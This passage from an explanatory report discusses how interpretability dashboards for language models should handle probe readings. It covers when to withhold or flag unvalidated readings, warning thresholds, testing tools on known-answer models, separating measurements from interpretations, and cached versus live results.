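Withholding a reading can also do harm, because an imperfect reading may be better than none. The NRC's 2025 guidance therefore distinguishes invalid data, which have failed a check, from unvalidated data, which nobody could check. It notes that unvalidated data may help trained users judge whether a plant is safe, and recommends marking the data clearly so that operators can use their judgement. The Polish question belongs in the unvalidated group. A researcher could open the raw score behind a warning, while a patient using the chatbot would see only why the score is missing.

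A simple calculation shows why the two should get different treatment. Let $q$ be the chance that a reading is misleading, $L$ the harm if it is, and $G$ the benefit if it isn't. Showing the reading does more good than harm if

$$(1 - q)\,G > q\,L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{G}{G + L}$$

If a misleading reading does nine times as much harm as a sound one does good, the makers should withhold a reading once $q$ exceeds 10%. For a researcher who is looking for ideas and will test them anyway, harm and benefit may be about equal, in which case the limit rises to 50%. The makers will rarely know the harm and benefit precisely, but they can usually say which of these situations they face.

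Warnings have their own cost, especially when unusual inputs are rare. Suppose the panel receives 10,000 prompts a day, of which 300 are unlike the test data. A check catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

$$300 \times 0.80 = 240, \qquad 9{,}700 \times 0.05 = 485$$

Two thirds of the 725 warnings are false, and users may learn to ignore all of them. A stricter threshold that catches 60% of unusual prompts and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones would produce 277 warnings, 180 of them correct. But the panel would miss 120 unusual prompts a day instead of 60. The better threshold again depends on how much harm a missed prompt can do.

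The NRC recommends grading alerts by how urgently someone has to act. The medicine panel should block the reading if the model version is wrong, replace the percentage with a reason if the language is untested, and show only a small note if the server is slow. The NRC's recommendation is expert guidance for trained operators, so makers of public dashboards should test whether their users notice the differences between alerts.

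### Testing the dashboard on models with known answers

These safeguards don't help if the dashboard itself has a bug. Such a bug is hard to find when the dashboard is showing an ordinary language model, because nobody knows what the correct reading would be. A *known-answer model* has inner workings that its makers built by hand, so they can predict what each tool should display. Running a tool on it tests whether the tool finds something that is certainly there, whereas random networks can expose false findings.

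*Compression Navigator*, a public demo with several interpretability tools, includes a model called "glassbox". Its developer stored facts at a fixed place in the residual stream, and visitors can look them up in the source code. In the logit lens, the probability of "Paris" should stay near zero until layer 3 and then jump to about 0.51. A jump at layer 2 would reveal an error in the display. Such errors are easy to make because the demo's logit lens counts layers from the embedding, while its causal tracing tool counts blocks from zero, so the same block is number 3 in the first tool and number 2 in the second.

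A second model, "handmade", uses the prompt text to look up its answers in a table outside the residual stream. The logit lens shows the answer with a probability of 1.00 from layer 1 onwards. The reading is numerically correct, but a viewer could easily conclude that the first layer worked out the answer. The developer included the model to show that tools of this kind can miss the mechanism completely. The model is a good test of a scope note, because only the note can prevent the wrong conclusion. The third model is GPT-2, where the answer builds up gradually over many layers.

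The makers of the medicine panel can check what appears on the screen without a complete model, by inserting an artificial activation with a known score.

| Test | Correct display | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activation with a score of 1.73 | Raw score 0.85, reading 72% | 0.97 would mean that someone doubled the weights; a reading of 85% would mean that the calibration is missing |
| Activation with a score of 0 | Raw score 0.50 | An error in the offset $b$ |
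| The same artificial activation, placed at layer 19 only | No effect on the layer 20 reading | The tool reads the wrong layer |
| A question in Polish | A reason and no percentage | The language check is off |
| Server switched off | An error and no "live" label | The tool passes off stored results as live |
| Model version changed | Stored readings name the old version | The key omits the model version |

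For the layer test, the makers should insert the activation only into the tool's copy, because in a running model a change at layer 19 would normally also affect layer 20.

Passing all six tests would show that the software does what its makers intended, but not that the probe is right about real prompts. Similarly, success on "glassbox" doesn't show that a tool can explain GPT-2, because glassbox's developer stored the facts in the way the tools were designed for. Failure is more informative, because if a dashboard misreads a model whose answer is in the source code, nobody should trust its readings of a larger model until the makers have found the cause.

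### Separating the metric from its interpretation

Published principles for other dashboards overlap with these rules. *Designing for Interpretation Uncertainty* (Inoue and Yasutake, 2026) addresses methods whose output has no agreed meaning yet. Its dashboard, TopoLA, analyses how students use an online course. It might group students with similar behaviour and display a count of 184 groups. The calculation is exact, but 184 groups could indicate harmful fragmentation or healthy diversity.

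TopoLA's design follows the principles that a dashboard should separate measurements from interpretations, disclose the interpretation in stages, and state the method's uncertainty openly. It therefore has three layers. The first contains only numbers, the second adds cautious descriptions, and the third suggests actions such as encouraging discussion in the forums. Teachers see the first two by default, while researchers see all three.

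This separation suits features well. A Neuronpedia page could present the activations as measurements and the label "phrases related to testing" as one interpretation of them. It is harder to apply to the medicine panel. The raw 0.85 is the measurement closest to the model's activations, but the calibrated 72% should come first because it is less likely to mislead. TopoLA has a similar difficulty because it colours its numbers by how much attention they deserve, which is already a judgement, even though Inoue and Yasutake call the colours provisional.

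*SRT Showcase* instead separates signals its developer has validated from those that are only observational. It describes entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, as its only validated signal of confidence, and offers the others for interpretation. This distinction is more useful to a viewer deciding what to rely on, but only if the screen makes it equally clear. The demo also attaches a fidelity score to each description of the model's state, "so you can judge how much to trust that readout". There is reason to be cautious about this score, because the experiments on natural language autoencoders show that descriptions with mostly false claims can still reconstruct an activation fairly well.

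The NRC notes that averaging duplicate sensors can improve the data if the system first excludes any failed sensor whose reading would distort the average. NVIDIA labels conflicting results "contested" and never averages them. If probes at layers 18 and 20 gave the ibuprofen question 70% and 74%, an average would lose little. If they gave 20% and 90%, an average of 55% would hide the disagreement, which is what the viewer most needs to know.

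Inoue and Yasutake report no formal user evaluation, so their principles are still proposals. They suggest a good measure for a future test, the share of confident interpretations that turn out to be wrong. A test of the medicine panel could use it to compare the complete display with the number 0.85 alone.

### Clutter and slow results

The complete panel has six parts, and many viewers will want only the first. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a paper on systems that answer questions about data tables, describes how users can't verify a result when given too little information and feel overwhelmed when given too much. The journalists in the workshop faced the same choice and preferred simple defaults with further explanation in layers. Publishers often leave uncertainty out. Before the workshop, Garro and colleagues looked through about 900 articles from 17 media outlets and found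 only 75 visualisations that showed it explicitly.

Layering the display keeps the main message clear, but people may never open the lower layers. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* cites a finding by Guo and colleagues that users look for explanations especially when a result doesn't match their expectations. Someone who expects the ibuprofen question to count as medical will see 72%, find it plausible and move on. People will therefore see the hidden details mainly when a reading surprises them, although an expected reading can be just as wrong.

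A reasonable compromise is to put an item on the front if it could change what the viewer does with this particular reading. For the ibuprofen question, the front would show the reading with its interval, the scope note, the two conditions that the makers have not confirmed, and the word "live". The passed language check and the full provenance record can go in the detail view. Smith and Mosier say that when users have hidden data, the display should carry a label saying that data are missing and should warn of significant changes in them. A line such as "1 check passed, 7 provenance fields" would serve as the label. If the language check later failed, it would move to the front as a warning.

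A cached reading loads faster than a fresh one, but it may not reflect the current model. Recomputing a result on Neuronpedia takes about ten seconds. For control rooms, the NRC sets a maximum response time of five seconds for a complex request and prefers less than two.

A dashboard could show the cached reading first, with its date, and compute a new one in the background. When the new reading arrives, it can highlight any change for a few seconds, as Smith and Mosier recommend for displays that update automatically. But a viewer may already have copied the old number, or may lose track of which number a colleague meant. A frozen result from a paper should never change in this way, so it needs a separate button for a live run.

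The right default also depends on how much computation the method needs. The chatbot has to process the ibuprofen question anyway to write a reply, and applying the probe adds almost no computation, so there is little reason to show a cached reading in the medicine panel for a new request. An autoencoder has to write hundreds of tokens for each activation, so it makes more sense to show the stored description with its date and let the viewer decide whether a new one is worth the wait.
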